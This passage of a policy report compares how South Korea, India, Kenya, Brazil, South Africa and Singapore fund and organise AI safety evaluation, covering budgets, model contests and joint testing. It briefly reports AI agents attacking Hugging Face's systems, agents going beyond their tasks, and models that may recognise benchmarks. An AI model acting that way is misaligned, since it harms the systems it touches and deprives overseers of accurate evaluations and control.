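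The National AI Research Lab in Seoul is a consortium of four universities led by KAIST, a science and technology university. Even after parliament approved a record AI budget, the lab's director, Kim Kee-eung, worried that catching up with today's leaders could leave too little money for fundamental research (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*). He also wanted the government to pay attention to students and young researchers. Safety research needs young people trained in fundamentals, because those who learn only to run today's benchmarks will struggle when models can recognise those benchmarks.

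In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea. About 50,000 were for the government's programmes, and the rest, roughly four-fifths, were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. The companies will use their chips for factories, cars and commercial services as well as AI research, and the chips used in factories will not help safety researchers at universities.

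Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, proposed that the government reserve some of its GPUs for university laboratories and small firms. He also said it should publish the allocation rules early. Safety evaluators would need only a small part of such a reserve, but they would need it before a model's release, when tests are most useful.

### The national model contest

In June 2025 the science ministry launched a contest to develop an AI model in South Korea that could reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. It chose five teams, and in January 2026 it eliminated the ones led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud's elimination was a surprise, since its parent runs the country's largest search engine. The ministry ruled that Naver Cloud's entry failed the originality test because its image-processing component used parameters from Alibaba's Qwen,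 a Chinese open-weight model.

That decision shows how the contest's aim differs from the aims of safety research. The ministry wanted a model that no foreign company could influence. Originality is a reasonable test of that, but it has little to do with whether a model is safe. Building on an open model also saves compute, and evaluators can learn a great deal from models that someone else trained.

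The start-up Motif Technologies filled a vacant place, and the ministry eliminated it in August. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The ministry said this was the tenth-best result in the world and the best from outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Experts could award up to 35 points and users up to 25, and Motif did less well on usability.

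LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in the competition. Officials praised LG's model for its reliability and risk management, so safety had at least some influence on the assessment. The government promised to increase its support from about 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs to about 1,000 for the second half of 2026. It plans to choose two finalists in February 2027.

The contest could give the safety institute training records and saved copies of the teams' models, which it can't get from an American developer. The state supplies the teams with GPUs, so it could ask for this material in return. Neither Lee nor the ministry mentions such a condition. It would cost the government very little, although the teams might object to sharing trade secrets with a body whose consortium includes other companies.

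### The frontier programme

By the autumn of 2026 the government doubted the design of its AI model contest. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had said the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". American and Chinese developers kept improving their models while the Korean teams tried to reach 95% of their performance. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that this had been just as predictable when the contest began, and that South Korea had lacked a strategy.

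The government plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) frontier programme in March 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Bae wants the contest's models for everyday use in industry and public services, and the frontier model for harder scientific problems and cyber threats. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the two tracks will stay separate. He expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would weaken the case for the contest's models.

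Most of the money would go to hardware. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) lists 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs, 800 billion for data and 25 billion for a talent scheme. These items total 4.675 trillion won, which is probably nearly the whole programme.

A cluster of this size could train the first Korean model to reach the AI Basic Act's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If each of the 10,000 GPUs were as fast as a B200 and ran at 30% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, this would take just under six months. Vera Rubin chips are faster, so training could take less time.

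The programme might also move South Korea away from the ecosystem-driven model. 서 reports that critics of the contest complained that dividing GPUs among several companies in the early rounds was too slow a way to catch up with the frontier. Nam writes that the ministry was considering a special company to build the frontier model but had not decided. One company with most of the compute would be much more like a national laboratory than a group of competing consortia. This could make safety research simpler to supervise, but nobody could compare several teams' methods any more.

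### How near Korean models are to the frontier

In October 2026, researchers at Seoul National University published a Korean-language benchmark with 9,396 questions. Foreign models scored highest in all seven parts, according to *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* (서, 2026). The table gives percentages, except for understanding emotions, which is scored in points.

| Subject | Best foreign model | Best Korean model | Gap |
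| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic science | Claude Opus 4.7, 99.12 | Kakao's Kanana 2, 95.41 | 3.71 |
| Following instructions | Google's Gemma 4 31B, 85.02 | Kakao's Kanana 2, 76.58 | 8.44 |
| Advanced science | GPT-5.5, 97.77 | Kakao's Kanana 2, 88.52 | 9.25 |
| Literature | Claude Opus 4.7, 98.76 | KT's Mi:dm 2.0 Base, 86.65 | 12.11 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.5, 96.29 | SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 Light, 82.18 | 14.11 |
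| Understanding emotions | Claude Opus 4.7, 79.23 | LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, 61.06 | 18.17 |
| Common sense and context | Claude Opus 4.7, 93.37 | LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, 69.77 | 23.60 |

The gap was smallest in basic science, but the best Korean model still made about five times as many mistakes as Claude Opus 4.7 (4.59% of questions wrong, compared with 0.88%). Model size explains only part of the difference. Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters, about the same as LG's EXAONE 4.0, yet it followed instructions better than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

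The benchmark did not test the contest's current models. LG presented EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, more than a year before the benchmark appeared, and had entered K-EXAONE 2.0 in the contest by August 2026. SK Telecom had a newer model, A.X K2, and the benchmark did not include Motif 3 or Upstage's Solar Open 2. The American models were also out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger ones by October. Scores were already close to 99% in two subjects, so the test could not have shown much of how the newer American models had improved.

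Developers' own results are not a good substitute. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) includes only two closed American models in its main Korean tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Both are fast, cheaper models, so the comparison doesn't show how far Solar Open 2 is from the frontier. *KLEAR* (2026) covers a fairer range of models, testing K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open alongside GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the Korean models come from the contest's first round.

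The gap has probably narrowed since the models in the university's table were released, as the ministry claims and Motif's tenth place suggests, but it is still wide enough to affect safety research. A team that studies only Korean models may miss abilities that appear first in stronger ones, so the institute needs foreign models even if the contest succeeds.

### Safety's share of the budget

For 2027 the government proposed to double its spending on AI safety technology to 15.2 billion won, or about $10 million, Haggard reports. The science ministry's AI budget in the same proposal was 9.42 trillion won. Safety technology therefore accounted for 0.16% of it:

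15.2 billion ÷ 9,421 billion ≈ 0.0016

The budget line for safety doubled from about 7.6 billion won, but its share of the ministry's AI budget hardly changed because that budget also rose by 84.3%, from about 5.1 trillion won. In 2026 the share was about 0.15%. At the average price implied by the budget, 385 million won per GPU (presumably including servers and other equipment), the whole safety line would pay for 39 of the 10,000 new chips.

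On 2 December parliament approved the national budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). It kept the science ministry's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won. *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026) reports that the ministry's total budget grew by 81.5 billion won during the parliamentary debate but gives no separate figure for safety. Meanwhile the government's research and development budget shrank by about 75 billion won (정, 2026, *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*).

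The amount parliament approved for safety is still unconfirmed, but the best estimate is that its share of the AI budget stayed near 0.16%. Parliament could have cut safety funding to zero or doubled it without changing the published AI total of 9.4 trillion won, because that figure is rounded and covers any amount from 9.35 trillion to just under 9.45 trillion.

The percentage is also an imperfect measure of effort. Other budget lines may cover some of the institute's running costs, and the ministry is separately funding defences against AI-assisted hacking. Safety tests need far less hardware than training does, so there is no reason to expect equal budgets. For a small institute, $10 million is a substantial sum. At the Cape Town programme's cost per fellow, it would pay for about 490 research fellows, although salaries in Seoul are higher.

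South Korea's safety work may be growing faster than the number of people available to do it. The government planned to give all 51 million residents free access to a chatbot running on Korean models by the end of 2026, and set aside 250 billion won for the service in 2027, 16 times the budget line for safety. Haggard supports the plan but warns that South Korea still has to build the capacity to evaluate how such systems affect hiring, credit and public services. If the institute has to examine those uses as well as frontier risks, its doubled budget may not be enough.

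### Evaluating American and Chinese models

Kim Myuhng-joo hopes the institute can take on a more ambitious role, inspecting American and Chinese AI systems if the two countries can't inspect each other's. He told 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, that South Korea would step forward if the need arose, but that it would first need both frontier technology and the skill to evaluate it. He thinks the UK leads in that skill, and his institute has spent two years trying to catch up.

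The idea addresses a practical problem with agreements to report AI accidents, which work only if each side believes the other's account. In September 2026 the United States proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of serious AI accidents, but China had not yet given a clear answer. Kim thinks AI may eventually have something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. AI models would be harder to track than nuclear material, however, because inspectors can count fuel rods and seal containers, while a copy of a model fits on a few hard disks.

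*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect such a role. It argues that because outsiders cannot fully explain how AI systems work, authority shifts to institutions that certify, audit and disclose. It adds that middle powers with technical skill and room for manoeuvre, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, can provide those services. This might create demand for an auditor, but both great powers would still have to accept the same one.

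The institute would first have to prove that it had tested the right model. It can do this for an open-weight model by comparing digital fingerprints. But the developer of a closed model could connect the evaluators to a safer version than the one its staff or its government uses. To check, the institute would need access to the developer's computers, and perhaps to training records. Each government would also fear that the evaluators might pass its secrets to the other side. Running the tests on the developer's machines would reduce that risk, but the evaluators would then depend on the developer to run them honestly.

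Before the first test, they would also need to agree on what counts as dangerous and who sees the results. Otherwise the side with the worse result could dispute the method afterwards. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at ETRI, told Kim that companies don't give a document authority just by writing it and calling it a standard.

Trust is the hardest requirement for South Korea to meet because it is a military ally of the United States. *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (Harold, 2025) describes it as a partner in the American competition with China over AI. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) argues that Seoul is aligning itself with Washington to build industrial and geopolitical leverage. In July 2026, the South Korean president's office announced chip partnerships between American and Korean firms worth $950 billion over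 five years. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether South Korea would report the dangers of American AI fairly when it has so much to gain from that technology.

South Korea's alliance with the United States does not guarantee access to American models. When the US government suspended foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, it made no exception for South Koreans. So South Korea could lose China's trust because of the alliance and still not get the American models it would need.

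Kim told British officials in August that South Korea would gladly take part in an evaluation run jointly by several safety institutes. This is more realistic than acting alone, because China might trust a team from several countries more than a team from one American ally. The International Network would need to change to run such an evaluation, because the United States is a member and China is not. A team that added India or Brazil and gave neither the United States nor China a veto over its findings would have a better claim to be neutral.

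Middle powers could also host talks without doing any testing. An opinion article in The Korea Times argues that South Korea and similar countries can bring the two sides together without seeming to seek dominance. Hosting requires much less technical access than testing, but it can't establish whether either side is telling the truth.

South Korea could start building a reputation for fairness now, without permission from the American or Chinese government. Its institute could run identical tests on downloadable Chinese models and on American models that anyone can use through an interface, then publish all the results and name each model. Although this would cover only released models, it would show whether the institute was willing to publish a bad result for an American company. A Chinese official would want to know that before giving the institute access to anything more sensitive.

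### What other countries could copy

The parts of the Korean approach that deal directly with safety are among the cheapest.

| Part of the Korean approach | What it requires | Could a poorer country copy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety institute inside an existing research body | A few dozen staff and freedom to publish | Yes |
| A consortium of universities and companies | Local specialists and a paid coordinator | Yes, if it has enough specialists |
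| Tests that reflect local language and law | Local researchers and modest compute | Yes |
| Legal duties for AI in hiring, healthcare and similar fields | Regulators who can check compliance | Partly |
| Agreements with foreign developers | A large market or something else developers want | Partly |
| A national frontier model | Trillions of won and thousands of new GPUs | Very few could |

The first three can reinforce one another. For example, KT's country-based safety benchmark used the institute's knowledge of Korean law and culture, and KT promoted the result. A country without an equivalent of ETRI could place an institute in a standards agency or a strong public university. This would save the cost of a new building and administration, but the country should decide in advance who may stop the institute from publishing.

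Memory chips are much harder to replace. In May 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix controlled about 90% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, according to The Diplomat (2025). American developers can't easily ignore a country that supplies such an important component. But South Korea relied heavily on foreign cloud companies, according to the same article, so its strength in memory chips did not make it independent.

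It is hard to tell how much the chips and the alliance contributed to the agreements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because South Korea also has many paying users, a new AI law and an institute that can run tests. A poorer country might get a similar memorandum by offering a large market or unusual expertise, but setting up an institute may not be enough.

South Korea's wealth also lets it run a contest in which most of the teams lose, because the engineers on the losing teams still have jobs at Naver, Kakao or Samsung. In a country with only a handful of safety researchers, a similar contest could leave the losers with no reason to stay in the field. Such a country would do better to copy the consortium without the eliminations and give every competent team a smaller but longer grant.

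## How India, Kenya, Brazil and other middle-income countries take part

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, two months after South Korea opened one. In October 2026, an Indian official still described the formal establishment of India's institute as a future step. An announcement is therefore weak evidence that a country does safety research. More useful details are which body does the work, its funding and staff, the models it tests, what it publishes and who uses the results.

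| Country | Main body | Public money for safety | Part in testing models | Known users of its work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, not fully set up | ₹20.46 crore over five years | No published test of a frontier model known | None known |
| Kenya | No working institute known; a technology envoy holds the seat in the International Network | No figure known | Joint tests of chat models and agents | Other network members |
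| Brazil | Data protection authority, which regulates developers | No separate figure known | No published test of a frontier model known | None known |
| South Africa | Non-profit groups and a university hub | No figure known; foreign funders pay for much of the work | Small research projects | Fellows and their mentors |
| Singapore (high-income) | AI Safety Institute at a university | S$50 million for its host centre | Led or co-led the network's joint tests | All network members |

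None of the four middle-income governments appears to publish how many people it employs for this work.

### India's hub and spokes

In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of India's upper house, asked whether the planned AI safety institute would advise or regulate, and how the government would choose the institute's members. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the written reply from the IT ministry (MeitY), answered neither question. It reported only that the government had held a consultation on the institute's scope and operating model.

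IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, in which a hub inside the IndiaAI Mission assigns projects to universities, research institutes and companies. The mission invited partners to apply in May 2025 and later extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July. According to IndiaAI, each partner would set up its own "cell" to do the assigned work. The institute's mandate includes building Indian benchmarks and preparing the country for next-generation AI systems.

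The design suits a country whose specialists are spread across many institutions. The hub can use professors' time without hiring them, and a cell in Kharagpur can work on Bengali while one in Chennai works on Tamil. But a cell's staff also have students to teach and papers to write, so a full-time evaluator at the hub, not a grants officer, has to set common methods, check the results and combine them.

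It is unclear how much of a hub exists. According to the 2025 call for partners, the government had already established the institute. Yet in October 2026 the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said the number of safety projects would rise after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Six days earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) had treated the institute as still missing. The institute probably exists as a programme that funds projects but not yet as an organisation with its own evaluators.

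### India's safety budget and projects

MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) allocates ₹20.46 crore (a crore is ten million), a little over $2 million, over five years to the mission's whole safety programme, of which the institute is only one part. These figures imply less money for the institute than the initial budget of ₹20 crore that reports often give.

| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Five-year allocation (₹ crore) | Share |
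| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for domestic models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency as for safety. Safety's share of its budget is close to South Korea's 0.16%, but South Korea proposed to spend more than four times as much on safety technology in 2027 alone as India allocated for five years. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a March report to India's parliament, still listed ₹20.46 crore for safety after two years of rapid progress in AI.

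Governments also don't always spend the money they allocate. *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, shows that the mission spent ₹19 crore in its first financial year. The government then cut the second year's budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the third. Even if the mission spends both years' budgets in full, it will have used about 18% of its total allocation in three of its five years.

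The safety programme has funded 13 projects. The first eight, which the ministry listed in December 2024, cover these subjects:

- removing learned information from generative models, at IIT Jodhpur
- synthetic data to reduce bias, at IIT Roorkee
- bias in healthcare systems, at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur
- explainable and private AI for security, at a defence institute in Pune and a company
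- privacy-preserving machine learning, at three institutes
- tools for measuring fairness, at IIIT Delhi
- ParakhAI, an open-source kit with which members of the public can help audit algorithms, from the non-profit Civic Data Labs
- Track-LLM, a framework for assessing the risks of language models, at Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham

Two of these, the work on removing information and Track-LLM, come close to frontier safety research. For example, a method that reliably erased an open-weight model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen would interest safety institutes. Most of the others deal with bias, privacy and explanation. Those are real problems, but this work would be of little use to an evaluator studying whether a model deceives its users.

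The second round drew more than 400 proposals, and a committee chose five, or about one in 80, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The chosen projects include resilience testing and bias audits. India therefore does not lack people who want to do such work, though the total does not indicate how many proposals were good. The committee took ten months to choose. With the earlier eight, the five bring the total to 13, the number Shrivastava gave a year later, so the programme apparently added no projects between October 2025 and October 2026. If the 13 projects received the whole allocation, each would get about ₹1.6 crore on average, or less than $200,000.

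Published results are harder to find than project titles. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". That is too harsh if taken literally, since Indian university researchers have published safety datasets, and the repairs to multilingual safeguards described earlier came partly from Indian institutions. The remark is more damaging as a criticism of the national programme, because the institute's mandate includes benchmarks and Vatsa's own university holds one of its first grants.

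The most promising users are standards bodies. The government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which writes technical standards, is a partner in three of the first eight projects and could make a fairness test mandatory for suppliers. There is no sign yet that a frontier developer has changed a model because of any of the 13 projects.

### What the New Delhi summit changed

The February 2026 summit gave India a chance to connect this work to other countries' testing. The summit's voluntary commitment on evaluating AI in under-represented languages fits the institute's mandate well. The government also presented national guidelines there. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) recommends "adequate resources" for the institute to do research, draft standards and testing methods, and work with international bodies. It also proposes a national database of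 AI incidents, which would need little compute.

Little seems to have changed at the institute itself by October. It had the same number of projects and had not yet been formally constituted. India also remained outside the International Network, despite wide support for its summit declaration.

Events later in the year produced the clearest change in official behaviour. In July, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Shrivastava cited the attack and Claude Mythos as reasons regulation was urgently needed. He wanted India to help write the rules and objected to the United States and China settling them between themselves. India would have a better claim to that role if it had test results to contribute.

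### Kenya's seat without an institute

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists Kenya, but not India, among the initial members of the network that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched at the Seoul summit. Countries did not need to have signed the Seoul statement to be members.

Countries did not need a safety institute to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding mission statement, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices" that facilitate AI safety and evaluation. Kenya's special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, as Mabonga reports in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in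 Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. India could presumably have named an office too, so its institute's slow start does not by itself explain its absence from the network.

The founders' reasons for choosing Kenya are not documented. Diplomacy is a plausible one, since President William Ruto made a state visit to Washington in the same week as the Seoul summit and the United States was the network's first chair. A network of nine rich members also had an obvious interest in including an African country. Kenya's team took an active part, writing fraud tasks as well as grading answers in Kiswahili.

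The institutions behind that team are much less visible than the envoy. According to the International Science Council (2026), a state department sets Kenya's research policy, a commission regulates research and a National Research Fund manages grants. None of these is an evaluation body, and Kenya has no dedicated AI law. Three other organisations might one day supply evaluators:

- Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT) has had an AI centre since December 2025, which JKUAT calls the national AI hub. In July 2026 the centre joined a UN-supported network for building AI skills. Its purpose is capacity-building, not testing.
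- The African Centre for Technology Studies, a Nairobi think tank, has opened an AI institute. ACTS's *Africa Marks a Historic Step towards Ethical AI Development* says it builds on a programme supported by Canadian, British and Swedish aid agencies.
- ILINA, the fellowship programme described earlier, trains researchers in governance and technical safety.

Kenya's National AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030 rests on three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. There appears to be no published figure for what the government spends on testing. On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet set up a standing committee to steer the strategy. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, published by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, lists the committee's tasks as innovation, productivity, public services, jobs and inclusive growth, along with suitable safeguards.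 The committee could fund a small evaluation team, but none of the listed tasks requires it to.

This makes Kenya's participation fragile. Thigo represented the country in the network and inaugurated the JKUAT centre. The president can dismiss an envoy at any time, and Kenya holds elections in August 2027. If the next government dropped the post, the testers would keep their skills but might have no office to represent them and no employer who needed those skills. Three or four permanent posts in a public university would protect Kenya's place in the network better than another strategy would.

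### Brazil's plan and its regulator

Brazil, like India, is outside the International Network. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* places Brazil in a "second wave" of countries where institutes are emerging. India is on the same list, so being listed does not prove that a country has a working institute. No Brazilian public body appears to have published a test of a frontier model.

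Brazil's government presented a national AI plan in July 2024 that called for spending about 23 billion reais (some $4 billion) by 2028. The plan would give 13.8 billion reais (60%) to business innovation, 5.8 billion to infrastructure and AI development, and 103 million (0.45%) to support for regulation and governance. The governance share is more than double India's, but governance covers more than safety research, and all of that money could go to lawyers and consultations. The plan also included a supercomputer meant to be among the most powerful in the world. Evaluators could use it, though few safety tests need a machine that large.

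Brookings considers Brazil a strong contender to become a hub for low-carbon AI because renewable sources supply 88% of its electricity. It also reports that Brazilian data centres compete with farms for water. Cheap clean power might attract foreign data centres, and Brazil could approve them on the condition that they give public researchers some access. Without that condition, a data centre in Brazil would be no more useful to the country's safety researchers than one abroad.

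Brazil's most effective body so far is its data protection authority, the ANPD. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of noncompliance. Meta switched off its generative AI features in the country. The ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier for them to object.

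Although the case concerned privacy and the ANPD did not test any model, a middle-income government changed a large developer's conduct within two months, which no joint test has yet done. It helped that Brazil is a market Meta didn't want to lose and that the authority could act under an existing law. As a result of the action, Brazilians went without the features for a while. To use the same power over dangerous abilities, the ANPD would need evidence that a model had them, which would require evaluators of its own or a partner with evaluators.

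Universities are the most likely partners. The University of São Paulo hosts a large AI centre that IBM and the state's research foundation set up in 2020. Researchers at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul and the University of Bonn have released small open models trained in Brazilian Portuguese, whose internals other researchers can study on ordinary hardware. Such groups have the skills for multilingual testing and interpretability. But most of their published work is on language technology and AI ethics, and nobody appears to have commissioned them to test frontier models on an ongoing basis.

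### South Africa and Malaysia

South Africa's efforts have come mainly from outside government, through the Cape Town fellowship and university hub described earlier. The country also has a regional supercomputing centre and a local developer of compact models. Brookings cites InkubaLM, a South African model for Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba, Hausa and Zulu that needs little computing power.

These resources would provide much of what an evaluation programme needs if one body directed their work. The supercomputing centre could run InkubaLM and several foreign open-weight models on the same prompts in five languages, and the fellows could study why the models' safeguards differ. No public body appears to have commissioned such work. Because the fellows are independent of government, no ministry can suppress their results, but their work can end if a foreign funder changes its priorities.

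In 2025 Southeast Asian governments backed Malaysia's proposal for an AI safety network under ASEAN, their regional association. The idea makes sense for countries that share languages and mostly lack safety institutes. Malay and Indonesian, for example, are close enough for testers to reuse much of each other's material. The network has yet to produce a test that its members ran together.

Such a test has a precedent, though Singapore led it. In late 2024 Singapore's technology regulator invited people from nine Asian countries, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam, to look for cultural bias in four language models. The participants supplied knowledge of their own societies, while the regulator chose the models and wrote up the findings, which it published in February 2025.

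### How Singapore came to lead

Singapore has no frontier developer. Its safety institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million (about $37 million). That money also covers privacy and other trust technologies, but although Singapore has fewer people than Bengaluru, the sum is about 16 times India's five-year allocation.

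The institute was useful to its partners from the beginning. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes how the Singaporean, American and British institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. All three ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that strong models had already mastered, to see whether they would get the same score.

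Singapore first measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to how each program picked out the final answer from the model's text and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction. On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, largely because the US team had spent more time on its instructions to the model.

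A government that saw only the first result could have concluded that the model made nearly three times as many mistakes as it did. An institute working alone might never have noticed the problem. The exercise also needed little computing. By the earlier rule, GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would take about two GPU-hours at 2,000 tokens each. Memory was the bigger obstacle, because the model takes up 810 gigabytes, too much for one standard eight-GPU server.

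In the same pilot, the Americans found that the model did much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English, and the members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer. Kenya was the only member with many Swahili speakers, and Nigeria, which has most of the world's Yoruba speakers, did not take part.

### Governments that put adoption first

Indian officials see their slow progress on frontier safety as consistent with the country's priorities. IT ministry sources said in September 2026 that the country was "not at the frontier end of it" and so had no reason to pause its research, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They said India had always focused mainly on applications and models that work for its people. Under the national guidelines, innovation likewise comes before "cautionary restraint", other things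 being equal, and regulators should prioritize real and present harm.

The case for this order of priorities is strong. The parliamentary committee's report describes a government chatbot that answers more than 8,000 farmers' questions a day and a pilot that sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025. A wrong sowing date can cost a family its season's income. Women already face AI-generated deepfakes, and children face harmful recommendation systems. A minister who moved money from these problems to testing whether a model might help build a weapon would have to justify the decision to voters who have been harmed by these problems but have never seen AI used that way.

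Kenya's Cabinet made a similar choice when it assigned its AI committee to work on jobs and public services. The choice doesn't mean that either country denies the larger risks. India's guidelines list loss of control among the dangers of AI and recommend compulsory human oversight in critical sectors.

But governments also need people who can evaluate present harms. The parliamentary committee asked India's agriculture department whether it had done any study before introducing AI on farms. The department replied that the government had set up a steering committee and was holding workshops, but named no study. People who can measure how often a farming chatbot gives dangerous advice in Marathi have most of the skills needed to test a frontier model in that language.

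The ministry's argument that India is not at the frontier is a good reason not to pause Indian research, but it does not justify leaving frontier models untested, because Indians use foreign models whether or not India builds any. Officials partly accept this, as the same ministry sources said they were tightening the rules for reporting incidents in which AI agents go beyond their tasks.

Events abroad have also delayed India's AI rules. On 8 October, the IT minister promised to publish a consultation paper on AI within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A country that puts applications first still has to write laws for the models frontier developers release, which is hard to do quickly without in-house experts.

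### What each strategy costs

Specialising in evaluation on Singapore's scale costs tens of millions of dollars, nearly all for people and software. A smaller version is possible, since the pilot needed a few engineers and two servers. In either case, evaluators depend on others for models, and without early access even those with excellent tools can only test models already on sale.

Spreading work across universities is cheaper than funding a central institute. India's 13 projects cost at most ₹20 crore, and the grants reach cities that a central institute would ignore. But the strategy has so far failed at coordination. The 13 teams work on 13 different subjects, so together they do not produce an evaluation of any one model, and without a staffed hub nobody is responsible for producing one. A modest fix would be for every team to run a common test each year in its own language, using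 the same models and scoring rules.

To join international tests, a government needs money for a few salaries and some travel, and the time of native speakers. Kenya's team gained experience in designing tests, and other members used its tasks. This is the most cost-effective strategy, but it is not open to every country, because the network has admitted no new ones since its launch. The group also decides which models to test and whether to publish the results.

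Building a domestic model first is by far the most expensive way to take part. India allocated 96 times as much to its innovation centre as to safety, not counting compute. The Takshashila Institution found that over 85% of about ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies had gone to domestic generative models. (That total is larger than the mission's spending up to March 2026, so part of it was probably approved rather than paid.) *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports that by August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals, for 12 large multimodal models and eight small language models. One result, the Chariot-1 family, came out in November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

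Supporters can say that this money buys independence, and the American order that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June gave them a good argument. The money also pays to train engineers who understand how models work internally. But it does not guarantee safety; in XL-SafetyBench, for example, Sarvam-105B detected far fewer Indian cultural mistakes than GPT-5.4. The mission could get much more safety research from the same money by asking subsidised developers for copies of their models saved during training and for time to test them before release. South Korea could do the same in its model contest.

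Pooling resources regionally looks efficient but has mostly not happened yet. South Africa's computing centre is a working example of shared hardware. Latam-GPT, an open language model led by Chile's national AI centre and built with help from institutions across Latin America, shows that neighbours can also share data and staff. Neither was designed for safety testing. In 2025 India's IT minister said the government planned to share GPU capacity with some Global South countries, as Aryan reported, but no country is known to have used it for a safety test.

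Agreeing on decisions is a bigger obstacle to pooling resources than money. Partners have to agree on which models to test first, whose language comes first and who may stop publication, and each has an incentive to let the others pay. One shared test would be easier to start with than a shared institute. For example, Kenya could share its Kiswahili tasks with testers in Tanzania and Uganda, who could check with a few weeks of annotation whether the results hold for their own speakers.

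These strategies compete more for people than for money. A country with 20 capable evaluators can't staff a national institute, a dozen university cells and a regional network at once. India has enough engineers to attempt several of these, but its main problem is that it has paid almost none of them to do safety work full-time. Kenya would do better to put its few specialists in one place, keep its seat in the International Network and use each joint test to train two or three more people. Brazil could start with its regulator, which developers already obey, and commission universities to supply it with evidence.

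## Whether middle-income countries should pay for frontier safety research

Brazil, India and Kenya could each afford a small team of evaluators. Whether any of them should pay for one depends on an argument with four premises:

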